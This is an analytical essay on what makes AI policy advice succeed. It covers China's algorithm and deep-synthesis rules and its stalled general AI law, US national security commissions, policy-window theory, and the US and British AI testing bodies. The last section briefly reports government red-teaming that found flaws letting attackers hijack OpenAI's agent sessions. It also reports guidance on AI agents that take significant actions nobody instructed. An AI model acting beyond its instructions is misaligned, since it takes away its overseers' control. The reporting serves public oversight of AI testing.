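The CAC had long controlled online content but knew less about algorithms. In early 2019 it asked an industry alliance, which CAICT leads in practice, to form a committee on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The committee held workshops with companies and academics, drafted a voluntary pledge, and wrote technical requirements that became the basis for a certificate for news apps. CAICT was working on the subject more than two years before the CAC published its first draft of the algorithm rules.

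The CAC may consult more than a hundred experts on one set of rules and asks some of them to write parts of the text. The choice of experts depends partly on which bureau is in charge and whom its head already knows. Two scholars at equally prestigious state universities could therefore have very different chances of being asked, which fits Zhu's finding about personal ties.

Some ideas reached regulators through the press. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an investigation of food-delivery workers who ran red lights to meet delivery times set by algorithms. The article drew on years of research by sociologists, including Sun Ping of CASS, and caused a public outcry. Less than a year later, the CAC's draft required companies to protect workers whose schedules are set by algorithms. Advisers who had worked on the rules told Sheehan that the article had led to this requirement.

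Zhu argued that Chinese institutes gain influence through direct channels to officials rather than public debate. The delivery workers' case is a limited exception. Sun already worked for a state academy, but it took a magazine article and widespread anger to get the rules to address the problem. The government acted on complaints about algorithms from scholars and journalists, but police often detained delivery workers who led strikes.

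Tencent, the private company behind WeChat, also changed the rules. In May 2020 its research institute proposed "deep synthesis" as a more neutral term than "deepfake". Chinese state media had never used the term before, but in January 2022 it appeared in the title of the CAC's draft rules on synthetic media. As with "focused research organizations" in the United States, the unusual name points to the source, though outsiders don't know how it reached the drafters. Tencent may have regretted the term's adoption, because its researchers had applied it to many kinds of AI-generated content and the final rules covered far more than face-swapping videos.

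The source of another provision is much less certain. It created a registry in which companies must describe algorithms that could affect public opinion. A law professor, Liu Deliang, had called for such a registry in 2016, and an expert whom the CAC consulted pointed to New York City's directory of algorithms used by its agencies. But Chinese officials already kept registers of websites, books and building projects, and the CAC had started one for blockchains in 2019, so Liu's proposal may have had no effect even though it came years before the government created the registry.

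The registry's purpose also changed after it became law. Liu wanted the public and regulators to be able to tell whether companies had tampered with search results. In 2023 officials began to withhold registration from AI models until they were satisfied that the models were safe, so the registry became much like a licensing system.

The generative AI rules changed most between draft and final version. In April 2023 the CAC proposed that training data and chatbot answers must be "true and accurate", which no developer could guarantee. Scholars and companies debated how to keep control of content without stifling a new industry, and the final version in July was much less restrictive. Their objections may have helped, but the government was already loosening its controls on technology to revive the economy, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025), so it is hard to tell how much influence they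 had.

Sheehan's account, like Stix's study of the European guidelines, starts from a success, so it can easily miss similar ideas that failed. Most of the drafting took place in private, and the advisers who described it had some reason to emphasise the parts they knew about. The case for Tencent's influence is stronger because it rests on dated, published text.

### The general AI law

A proposed general law on AI has made much slower progress, although its advocates work at some of China's best-placed institutions. In mid-2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it would prepare a draft AI law for the legislature. That August a CASS team published a complete model law, which appeared in English as DigiChina's *Translation* (2023). A second group, led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, wrote its own draft. The group included a senior engineer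 from CAICT, according to *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues).

The CASS team wanted a dedicated AI regulator and licences for high-risk activities. Zhang's group specified when developers, providers and users would be liable for misuse, and would have let companies train models on copyrighted work in most cases. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe the CASS model as centralised and precautionary, and the draft from Zhang's group as more flexible. They may not be entirely neutral, since two of their five names also appear on *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues), a later version of the CASS draft.

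In July 2023 Sheehan thought that an official draft could appear by the end of 2024, followed by 6 to 18 months of revision. China's legislature, the National People's Congress, included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* reported in 2026 that the government had still not published an official draft.

The delay came despite think tanks' access to the legislature. Geopolitechs reported that several members of the legislature formally proposed an AI law in 2025. One of them was Quan Heng, the party secretary of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences. Few think tank leaders anywhere can submit a proposal to a legislature as one of its members.

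Officials have since promised to move faster. Wu Zeng, a vice minister of justice, said in May 2026 China would speed up AI legislation, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy*. Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, made a similar promise on 3 November. Wang also described safety standards covering an AI system's whole life, transition periods for companies and trial schemes in particular industries, according to a Vietnamese report, Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*. Neither report gives a date for a general AI law, and China had not enacted one by early December.

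Meanwhile, narrower measures kept passing. A revised Cybersecurity Law with provisions on AI took effect on 1 January 2026, according to People's Daily's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*. In April the government finalised trial rules that require organisations developing AI to arrange ethics reviews, according to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. In late November the National Data Administration asked for comments on [a draft policy about data for AI], etnet reported.

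Scholars at state institutions contributed to both kinds of measure, so their state affiliation cannot explain why the narrow rules passed first. A more likely reason is the number of agencies that have to agree. The CAC could draft rules on a subject it already controlled and have a few ministries co-sign them. A general law has to get through the State Council and the legislature, and it affects nearly every ministry. The new regulator that CASS proposed could also take work from the CAC and other agencies, which would give them a reason to resist the proposal.

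The government may also prefer to wait. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) reports that a legislative official outlined a "tailored approach" to AI law in an article this spring. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation*, a Chinese firm's newsletter on Mondaq, argues that industry-specific rules should come first because a general law would be too vague for such different uses of AI.

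The scholars' drafts can be useful without becoming law. Zhang told Global Times that her group's draft also presented China's ideas on AI governance to the rest of the world. Parts of either draft may have been included in narrower rules. Because the drafts are public, researchers can compare them clause by clause with those rules, and with an official bill if one appears. They can't do the same for the thousands of confidential reports that Chinese institutes send to leaders each year.

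## Is it standing that gets proposals adopted, or agreement and timing?

In China, advisers with similar standing succeeded with some AI proposals and failed with others. A government may adopt a close adviser's proposals because of that closeness, because it already wanted them, or because a disaster has just made action urgent. In either of the latter cases, an adviser with much less standing might have done as well.

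### Why a high adoption rate may not show influence

Governments choose when to ask for advice, and they often ask after deciding to act. After a bomb killed 241 American servicemen at a Marine barracks in Beirut in 1983, Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger sponsored a commission to investigate. According to one of the reviews in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), he did so to advance reforms he already favoured.

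This habit alone can produce a large gap in adoption rates between insiders and outsiders. Suppose a government is considering 100 reforms and will carry out 30 of them whatever anyone advises. It appoints panels to study 20 of the 100, including 16 that it intends to carry out, and think tanks write about the other 80. If the panels and think tanks recommend every reform they study, the panels' adoption rate will be 80 per cent (16 out of 20) and the think tanks' will be 17.5 per cent (14 out of 80), even though neither group influenced the government's decisions.

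A government can also word a panel's mandate so that the panel can't give an unwelcome answer. In February 2004 President George W. Bush created a commission under former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman to find out why American intelligence agencies had been wrong about Iraq's weapons. Jordan Tama's *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011) reports that Democratic leaders objected because the mandate didn't cover how the White House had handled the intelligence. The commission made 74 proposals for reform, but that subject was outside its mandate.

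Even with broad terms of reference, advisers may leave out proposals they expect ministers to refuse. A body with 15 ideas might withhold six for this reason and submit the other nine. If ministers adopted eight of them, its adoption rate would be 89 per cent. If it had submitted all 15 and ministers had adopted the same eight, the rate would have been 53 per cent, even though the government would have done the same things.

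An adviser who leaves out hopeless proposals may still have influence. Someone who expects ministers to refuse a licensing scheme for AI companies may propose a reporting duty instead, and ministers may accept it even if they had never considered one. Officials try to predict reactions too. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) gives the example of European farm policy, where the European Commission probably expects farmers' groups to fight any reform and writes its proposals accordingly. The groups then have influence even when they do little visible lobbying.

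### Panels that governments appoint to delay a decision

Governments sometimes commission advice because they don't want to act. A *Washington Post* reporter joked in 1987 that you could bury something in Washington either by digging a hole or appointing an advisory commission. Herbert Hoover admitted in his memoirs that as president he had created commissions mainly to keep his critics busy, according to Tama's essay *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2011). The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* mentions similar complaints about panels that Congress creates, including that legislators use them to avoid difficult decisions and mostly ignore their recommendations.

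A panel like this will have a low adoption rate however good its advice is. Its members may have an official mandate, a budget and regular meetings with senior officials, but the government commissioned the panel to gain time, not to get its report. An average for all commissioned panels therefore includes both kinds of panel whose success or failure the government had arranged in advance.

The two kinds of panel are hard to tell apart when a government appoints one, and sometimes the government itself is wrong about which kind it has. Bush created the Robb-Silberman Commission largely to reduce political pressure before an election, and a *New York Times* editorial suggested that the commission need not have published its report. But Bush then told agency heads to explain how they would carry out each proposal, and White House adviser Frances Townsend met with them often to press them. Within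 a year the FBI had a new national security branch, whose budget came under the director of national intelligence, and the Justice Department had a new national security division.

These reforms are some of the best evidence that a commissioned panel can change what a government does. A senior official told Tama that the White House hadn't considered such large changes before the commission reported. The FBI's director opposed the reform that affected the bureau. A senior FBI official agreed that the bureau had resisted and that the reorganisation happened because the commission had persuaded Bush to insist on it. This account is more convincing than a commissioner's would be, because the official had no obvious reason to flatter the commission.

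Appointing a panel can also backfire. After the Detroit riots of 1967, President Lyndon Johnson asked a commission under Otto Kerner, the governor of Illinois, to study civil disorder. Its report blamed white society for the conditions in black city neighbourhoods and implied that Johnson's social programmes weren't working. The report sold more than two million copies but led to no significant change in policy.

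### Added influence: an example

An adoption rate can overstate or understate a body's influence, so we need to compare what the government adopted with what it would have adopted without the body's proposal. The difference is the body's added influence.

Suppose an inside body and a think tank each make ten AI proposals to the same government:

| | Inside body | Think tank |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals made | 10 | 10 |
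| Proposals adopted | 9 | 3 |
| Of these, the government would have adopted anyway | 8 | 0 |
| Added influence | 1 | 3 |

The inside body had 90 per cent of its proposals adopted and the think tank 30 per cent, but the think tank changed three decisions and the inside body only one. A donor who wanted to change policy would have got more from the think tank, though the inside body's list would have been more useful to an official who wanted to know which proposals were likely to become policy.

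The example doesn't show that standing is useless. The think tank may have succeeded with three ideas that nobody else had thought of, and an inside body might have got all ten of its proposals adopted. To find out what standing contributes, we would have to compare the same proposal made at the same time by a body with standing and by one without it. Added influence instead measures the combined effect of a body's ideas, effort and position.

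Overlapping proposals make added influence harder to calculate. If two think tanks propose the same rule and either could have persuaded the minister alone, neither has any added influence by this definition, because the other would have been enough, even though together they changed the decision. This is common in AI policy, where several organisations often ask for the same thing in the same month. Advisers can also bring a decision forward. If a panel leads a ministry to require accident reports in 2027 instead of 2029, whether this counts as added influence depends on when someone checks.

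### Three ways to measure influence

Nobody can observe what a government would have done without a proposal, so researchers have to estimate it. Dür reviewed three methods they had used to study interest groups in the EU and found serious problems with each.

Process tracing reconstructs the steps between a group's request and the final decision. Researchers look at what the group wanted, whom it met, how officials responded, and whether the group was satisfied with the result. Maria Green Cowles used this method to argue that the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of business leaders, helped bring about the Single European Act, a 1980s treaty. She pointed to the group's access to leading decision-makers, the appearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the timing of its campaign. Sheehan's history of China's algorithm rules takes a similar approach.

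Researchers who trace a decision closely can consider other explanations for it, but they rarely find evidence for every step. If the important conversation took place in private, they may wrongly conclude that nothing happened. They often rely on interviews, in which lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their influence and officials to deny it. They also lack a common standard for judging how influential a group was. An oil companies' association strongly opposed an EU compensation fund for oil pollution and helped prevent its creation. The researcher who studied the case judged that the association wasn't particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions, but Dür thought a group that got what it wanted should count as highly influential.

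A simpler method is to ask the groups themselves, their rivals or outside experts who has influence. The answers can cover every route to influence, including private ones, but they measure reputation. In surveys on European trade policy, campaign groups complained that business had far more influence than they did, while business lobbyists complained about the power of campaign groups. Experts may also repeat common beliefs, such as that large companies are powerful. If most experts assume that official bodies have more influence than think tanks, their survey answers will reflect that assumption, whether or not it is true.

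The third method compares what each group wanted with what the government did. Suppose a think tank wants companies to report AI accidents within three days, and the ministry first plans to allow 30 days but finally allows 12. The gap between them has shrunk from 27 days to nine, so under this method the think tank gets credit for a move of 18 days. Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz made similar calculations for 15 proposed EU laws, using the positions of ministries and interest groups in four countries.

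This method can detect influence that leaves no trace in the records, and researchers can apply it to many decisions. But the ministry may have moved for other reasons, such as a serious accident or pressure from parliament. The method can also miss influence. If the ministry had kept to 30 days, the method would have shown no influence, even if the think tank's objections had stopped companies from getting the 60 days they were demanding. If officials had proposed 12 days from the start because they expected the think tank to object to anything longer, there would have been no movement to measure.

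Counting successes also treats every issue as equally important. Dür notes that a group may get its way on only 20 per cent of issues but win on every issue it really cares about.

Dür concludes that process tracing probably underestimates influence and that comparing aims with outcomes probably overestimates it, so combining them may reduce the error. Both errors are likely to be larger for state-embedded bodies than for think tanks. A state-embedded body often shares the government's aims, so the outcome will match its proposals even if it had no effect. Its most important conversations are also less likely to leave public records. If the two methods gave different results for such a body, it would be hard to know which result to trust.

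### Policy windows

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) gives the best-known account of why timing matters. Between 1976 and 1979, Kingdon held 247 interviews with people in and around the US government who worked on health or transport. He concluded that problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely separately. Specialists may work on a proposal for years before a problem gets enough attention or a new administration arrives looking for something to do. A policy window opens when all three come together.

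One of Kingdon's cases was the health maintenance organisation, which provides medical care for a fixed fee paid in advance. Groups of doctors had run such schemes for decades. In 1970 the Nixon administration was looking for a cheap way to slow the rise in medical costs, and Paul Ellwood, a physician who ran a research group in Minnesota, suggested these schemes to senior health officials. Nixon endorsed the idea in 1971, and Congress passed a law to support it in 1973.

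Ellwood had access but no official position, and the idea was much older than the decision. The same suggestion would probably have failed five years earlier. The alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026 similarly revived an older idea, government testing of advanced AI.

Kingdon's theory does give standing a role. He found that presidents, their appointees and prominent legislators have the most influence over which subjects get attention, while less visible specialists, such as academics, career officials and congressional staff, have more influence over which solutions the government considers. A president's standing may therefore help to open a policy window, but an adviser needs a finished proposal and someone in government who will read it.

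An open window can't explain why a proposal succeeded if the success is the only evidence that the window was open. Like Stix's claim about standing, this explanation needs a test that doesn't depend on the result.

### Crises, mandates and unanimity

Tama came closer to such a test by defining a crisis in advance as a disaster or a government scandal. His chapter *The Impact of National Security Commissions* analyses all 51 US national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. Each was a temporary panel with at least one private citizen and only advisory powers.

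Tama measured each commission's success in two ways. He checked whether the government adopted its main proposals, fully or in part, within two years. He also interviewed 209 commissioners, staff members and officials and asked them to rate a commission's impact on policy from one to five. The median score was 2.95. The lowest, 1.33, went to a commission on women in the armed forces, and the highest, 4.61, to the commission on the 11 September 2001 attacks.

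Commissions had more impact if they followed a crisis, if the executive branch created them and if their mandates were narrow. FDD (2025), a memo from the think tank that hosts the Solarium Commission's successor project, gives some of Tama's averages. Governments implemented about half of the recommendations from commissions that the executive branch created in response to a crisis, and about 31 per cent where there was no crisis.

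A gap of nearly 20 percentage points is large, but it doesn't measure how much influence the commissions added. After a disaster, a government is under pressure to act and might have adopted many of the same reforms without a commission. Crisis commissions could therefore have a higher adoption rate but less effect on each decision. Tama's case studies, such as the one on Robb and Silberman, are better evidence on this point than the averages. With only 51 commissions, it is also difficult to separate overlapping causes.

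FDD presents the Cyberspace Solarium Commission as an exception because much of its advice became policy, even though Congress created it without a crisis and gave it a broad mandate. But if only full implementation counts, its implementation rate after two years was almost exactly the average for commissions created without a crisis.

Perhaps the clearest evidence that timing matters is a proposal that failed before the September 11 attacks and succeeded after them. In January 2001, a commission led by two former senators, Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, warned that terrorists would probably attack the United States on its own soil within 25 years. It proposed a national agency for homeland security. President Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney declined to be briefed on its recommendations, and the press barely covered them. After the attacks, Senator Joseph Lieberman invited Hart and Rudman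 to testify and introduced a bill based on their main proposal. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002.

The commission's members, mandate and report were the same before and after the attacks, so its standing can't explain why Congress ignored the proposal in January and took it up in the autumn. But standing may have helped after the attacks. Lieberman could call two former senators, one from each party, who had predicted the attack in an official report. A think tank with the same proposal might have had to compete with dozens of others. One congressional aide told Tama that the department wouldn't exist without the commission, though an aide can't be sure of that.

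The 11 September commission is a harder case for Tama's theory. Congress created it and gave it a broad mandate, both of which should have reduced its impact, but it had the highest score. It did follow a crisis, its members agreed on a single report, and they campaigned for their proposals afterwards. Their best-known proposal, a single director for all the intelligence agencies, dated back at least to a 1971 government report. Bush and the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees at first opposed it. Congress adopted it in 2004 but gave the director much weaker powers over budgets and staff than the commission wanted.

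Tama thinks unanimity matters because it shows politicians that people from both parties can accept a proposal. More than two-thirds of the commissions he studied issued unanimous reports. By contrast, only 11 of the 18 members of a 2010 commission on the federal debt supported its final plan, and neither President Obama nor Congress had adopted it when Tama wrote about it in 2011. Twelve of the 18 were serving members of Congress, who faced the same party pressures on the commission as in their ordinary work.

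Having serving legislators as members helped the Solarium Commission, because they could put its proposals into the defence act. That advantage probably depended on the subject, since few voters object to a new cyber office but nearly everyone has an opinion on taxes and pensions. Unanimity is also hard to interpret, because commissioners agree more easily on proposals that Congress would find easy to pass anyway, and they can reach agreement by dropping the harder ones.

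Standing is important to Tama's explanation. He argues that commissions get their power from political credibility, which comes from their independence, their members' reputations and the presence of both parties, and that a crisis gives them the chance to use it. But his data don't allow a comparison with think tanks' credibility, because all 51 panels had an official mandate. This kind of credibility also doesn't come from being close to the government. A panel of the president's friends might have very little of it, and a think tank could gain some by assembling respected people from both parties.

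Scholars also disagree somewhat about how much these commissions achieved. Amy Zegart, a political scientist, reviewed 12 commissions and task forces on intelligence and counterterrorism between 1991 and the 2001 attacks, and found that governments had done little about their main proposals. Her finding mostly agrees with Tama's, since few of those panels followed a major crisis. But Holsti and colleagues point out that Tama also set a lower standard for success. He counted a panel on the 1998 embassy bombings in East Africa as a success because it led to more money for embassy security, even though it didn't change how the country thought about terrorism.

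### How often does anything change?

Commissions are unusual because someone in government has asked for their advice. To find out how ordinary proposals do, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, studied 98 issues on which people were lobbying the US federal government. They chose lobbyists at random and asked each what issue they had worked on most recently, so that the sample wouldn't consist only of famous disputes. They then identified everyone active on each issue and followed the issues from 1999 to 2002. Baumgartner (2008), in *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington*, counted 214 sides in these disputes, slightly more than two per issue.

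The researchers found that 60 per cent of the lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. Groups defending an existing policy have an advantage in Washington because they can stop a bill in committee, in either chamber or by presidential veto, while its supporters have to succeed at every stage. But when policy did change, it tended to change a lot.

*Lobbying and Policy Change* reports that groups' resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. The researchers measured resources by adding up each group's members, budget, staff, hired lobbyists and spending on lobbying and campaigns, according to AlterNet's *In-Depth Study Shows that the Primary Effect of Lobbyists Is to Block Change*. Dür adds that business groups in the study were only slightly more successful than others.

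Money may still influence policy. Existing laws reflect many earlier fights, which rich groups may have won. According to a review published by the Cato Institute, money helps groups enter the contest, and the problems of poor people hardly appear among the issues. A random sample of the issues lobbyists work on can't include those for which nobody can afford a lobbyist.

The study suggests that a larger budget won't do much for a think tank's proposal if it has to overcome an established policy. It is less informative about standing. Researchers can't use money as a measure of standing, because a rich trade association may have no official role and a statutory committee may have a tiny budget. In the study, elected officials did carry more weight than lobbies, so an adviser they trust could do better than one with more money. But a group may also have powerful allies because they already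 liked its proposal.

The results also suggest that a think tank trying to overturn a law will usually have a lower adoption rate than a panel that a ministry has asked to improve a programme, even if both have the same standing.

### Public support and the cost to industry

None of these studies is about AI. In *GPS-BENCH*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) used AI models to simulate how governments, companies and other groups respond to AI policies, and compared the results with what actually happened. In an early version of the system, models played politicians, companies and the public, and estimated the chance that a government would adopt a rule. The researchers assumed that politicians want to be re-elected and that voters care about specific harms, such as job losses and scams.

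They tested this version on 48 real decisions from 2023 to 2025, describing each without names or hints about the result. The simulation predicted 37 of them correctly, or 77 per cent. It got 95 per cent of the decisions right where the incentives were clear, but only 66 per cent of the harder ones. The scoring was fairly generous, since any estimate between 25 and 75 per cent counted as correct for rules still pending or passed only in part.

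The researchers also used polls to rate public concern about the problems that 11 AI measures address, and their own judgement to rate how much each measure would cost industry. Governments had adopted all three measures with high public concern and low cost, such as bans on scam calls with AI-generated voices. They had adopted only one of the five costly measures. On a scale from zero to one, public concern averaged 0.68 for the adopted measures and 0.47 for the others.

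To check that the models weren't just relying on memorized news, the researchers changed the circumstances of five real decisions. When they moved a vetoed bill on advanced AI models to the week after a catastrophic AI attack, its estimated chance of adoption rose to 82 per cent. For a ban on election deepfakes that had passed in reality, the estimate fell to 30 per cent when the public was unaware of the problem and compliance was expensive. The estimates changed in the expected direction in all five cases.

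These results fit the idea that a proposal succeeds when voters want it and companies don't much mind. California's SB 53, which required less of companies than the bill the governor had vetoed, is one example. The researchers built these motives into the simulation, so it shows that the assumptions predict many outcomes fairly well, but it can't establish that public support and cost are the real causes. Le and colleagues now describe this version as a forerunner of their main system and no longer present its accuracy as a current result.

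The simulation also did not account for who proposed a rule, so a minister's own adviser and an unknown think tank would get the same estimate for the same text. If official bodies tend to propose cheap and popular rules, some of the apparent effect of cost and popularity could be due to standing, or some of the apparent effect of standing could be due to cost and popularity.

Two of the 11 measures suggest that public concern and cost don't fully explain adoption. The researchers gave the EU's transparency rules for general-purpose AI models and a comprehensive US federal AI law the same score for public concern (0.50) and rated both as costly. The EU adopted its rules, but Congress didn't pass the law. The researchers attribute the difference to Europe's stronger habit of regulating. Another possible reason is that the EU rules were part of a bill from the European Commission, whose proposals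 the EU's legislators normally have to consider, while advisers in Washington can't count on Congress even voting on theirs. One pair of cases isn't enough to choose between these explanations.

Forecasts from the main version of the system, which uses real policy documents, also suggest that where a proposal is made matters. They were scored by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on measures that passed and the accuracy on measures that failed, so guessing would score about 0.50. Forecasts from the text of a bill scored 0.80. Adding a list of dated events that preceded the bill raised the score to 0.89, which supports Kingdon's view that timing matters. But forecasts from the jurisdiction alone scored 0.86.

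Much of that score probably reflects how the researchers collected their data. Of the 558 AI-related bills they found in the US Congress, only 14 became law, while policies from other countries often enter such collections because a government has already adopted them. Knowing that a measure comes from Congress is therefore enough to predict that it failed. A fairer test of standing would compare bills within one legislature, record whether each came from a commission, a ministry or a think tank, and check whether knowing the source improved the forecast after accounting for cost, public support and recent events.

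## What does a body lose by moving closer to government, and can its design prevent that?

The US government's AI testing centre has had three names in about three years. The Commerce Department founded it inside NIST in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described the new centre as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The centre had no statute of its own, so the administration could change its name and purpose without asking Congress.

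CAISI tests advanced models for dangers such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with the companies that build them. It cannot stop a company from releasing a model, so its influence depends on what others, increasingly including White House staff, do with its findings.

### The US testing centre

The US centre had $10 million a year and no permanent leader in November 2026, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Its British counterpart's budget was about eight times as large. Two unnamed former officials disclosed that the White House had asked the US centre's staff to report to it informally.

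Estimates of the centre's budget differ. The Institute for Progress (IFP) put it at $15 million and calculated that the centre would need at least $84 million a year to do the work on preparing for new AI capabilities that the AI Action Plan assigned it. By either estimate, the centre has less than a fifth of what IFP thinks it needs.

CAISI's directors have not lasted long. In April 2026 the White House asked Collin Burns to resign days after he took charge. The Washington Post reported that officials had discovered he used to work for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. The administration gave no reason, though an official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim, according to Bennet (2026),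 in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, then became acting director.

The centre has stopped publishing most of its model assessments but not everything it writes, although the Associated Press also reported that it had stopped publishing its research. In June, White House officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing assessments while the government carried out Trump's new order on AI testing, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. The centre continued testing internally. Officials also had it take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

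At least one assessment came out after that. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), released on 17 July, found that the Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download) at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of an American model from six months earlier. The assessment was still the only news item on the centre's page in late November. The administration had little reason to hold back a report on a foreign competitor, but one report is too few to show that officials were deciding what to publish based on a model's nationality.

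The centre has also continued to issue general guidance. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which the centre wrote with the two security agencies in October, sets out ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take. One practice is to notify the government. According to NIST, by early December the centre was also seeking comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability people gain from using AI. Comments are due by 22 February 2027.

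The centre still tells companies how to test, but it has mostly stopped publishing its own test results. That is a serious loss even if every report it publishes is accurate. Suppose it tests 100 models, 80 pass and 20 fail, and officials withhold all the failures and half the passes. The public sees 40 favourable reports, all of them true. A third of the 60 unpublished results are failures, and nobody outside government can tell which.

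Critics of the centre's closer tie to the White House told the Associated Press that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, objected that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others thought that working closer to the president could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money.

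The hopeful reading has some support, because the centre had not done well at a distance from the White House, and an office that works for the White House directly would be harder to overlook. A White House memo on national security in June mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but not the centre. Some officials also believed that Trump's June order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. In July the White House started Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities. It named the Commerce Department as a participant but not the centre, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

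But White House officials had removed a director and stopped the reports while the centre was still inside the Commerce Department. In Halligan's terms, the government's control over the centre was already high, whatever its location. Moving closer may therefore reduce its independence less than the critics fear, but it could still make that control easier to use and harder for Congress to see. The planned move of three senior officials to the White House, which Reuters reported in October, carries the same risk.

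It is also unclear what the government wants the centre to do. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what role government testing has if companies are also supposed to set up their own evaluation teams and hire outside ones. OpenAI seems to think it has a role, since it called for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities. A company that has to deal with Washington may well prefer testers it already knows to unfamiliar security officials.

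### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's institute also began in 2023 and also lost the word "safety" from its name in 2025, but it has had a steadier life:

| | US centre | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million or $15 million | About $80 million, going by the Associated Press |
| Place in government | Part of NIST, in the Commerce Department | Part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
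| Law of its own | None | None |
| Access to companies' models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Publication | Guidance; few model assessments since June 2026 | Research papers, free testing software and reports on trends in AI |

Ministers had given the institute £240 million by January 2026. If that money was for four years, it would be roughly $80 million a year at about $1.30 to the pound, which fits the Associated Press's comparison.

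Publication is the clearest difference. The institute has released Inspect, a free program that outside researchers can use to test models, and a public report on trends in the most advanced systems. It withholds some findings because companies give it access to unreleased models partly on the understanding that it will do so, and because describing how to defeat a safeguard could help an attacker.

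Companies have used both bodies' findings. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American centre had found two new flaws in its ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. Combined with another kind of attack, the flaws would have let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. British testers sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Companies can act on such findings without a government decision, and they usually want to fix a flaw that someone has shown them. There is much less public evidence that either government has changed a law or refused to buy a model because of a test.

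The British institute has done better, but not because of its legal status. It is a unit inside a ministry, and the promise to make it a statutory body was still unfulfilled in January 2026. Ministers narrowed its work by announcement in February 2025, when they renamed it and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Lutnick had the same power in Washington. The institute has had ministers who wanted it to succeed, but a different government could cut its budget or stop its reports without passing a law.

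### Why adoption makes independence matter more

The two testing bodies fit what Stix called an analyser, which gathers information for decision-makers. Stix argued that an analyser is more influential the likelier decision-makers are to adopt its work, and that this influence will probably affect its political or financial independence. The article doesn't say how. Influence might attract interference, since a minister gains nothing by pressuring a body that everyone ignores. Or it might make the body's biases more harmful, which would give the public a stronger reason to want the body independent.

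Government can interfere with an analysis without giving orders. Stix points out that the people who request an analysis may also supply the information for it, in which case the analyser depends on them to be accurate and complete. They may also frame the question so narrowly that the analyser never looks at the real problem. The British Treasury's question to its AI panel was somewhat too narrow in this way.

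Stix wanted a developer, the body that writes proposals, to be politically independent enough that its suggestions are "not only wanted but also needed". It would answer requests and also look for blind spots on its own initiative, and governments would still act on its proposals.

These aims conflict. A body that also proposes reforms ministers don't want will usually have a lower adoption rate than one that proposes only what they want, even if it has more added influence. If a high chance of adoption defines a developer, the second body fits the definition better.

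Stix's remedy is a mandate that lasts longer than an election cycle and doesn't depend on the political agenda of the day. This is sensible because a director whose job ends when the government changes has a reason to please it, and a body that may close in two years is unlikely to study a problem ten years away.

In the same passage, though, Stix compares the developer with commissioners for future generations, whom several governments appointed to represent people not yet born, and reports that most of these efforts failed after a short time. Israel's parliament created such a post in 2001 but did not fill it again after the first commissioner's five-year term. Hungary's parliament elected a commissioner in 2008, and within four years a new majority had turned the independent office into a deputy's post under the general ombudsman. Stix takes these failures as a sign that it is hard to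 add a long-term office to a government built for short-term decisions, but they equally suggest that a legislature can take back the mandate it gave.

Wales has kept its commissioner since 2016. The post has a seven-year term, longer than a Welsh parliamentary term. Public bodies must publish their responses to the commissioner's recommendations, and must take reasonable steps to follow them unless they have a good reason not to. But Labour, which created the post, led every Welsh government for the post's first ten years, so the design was not tested under a hostile government in that time.

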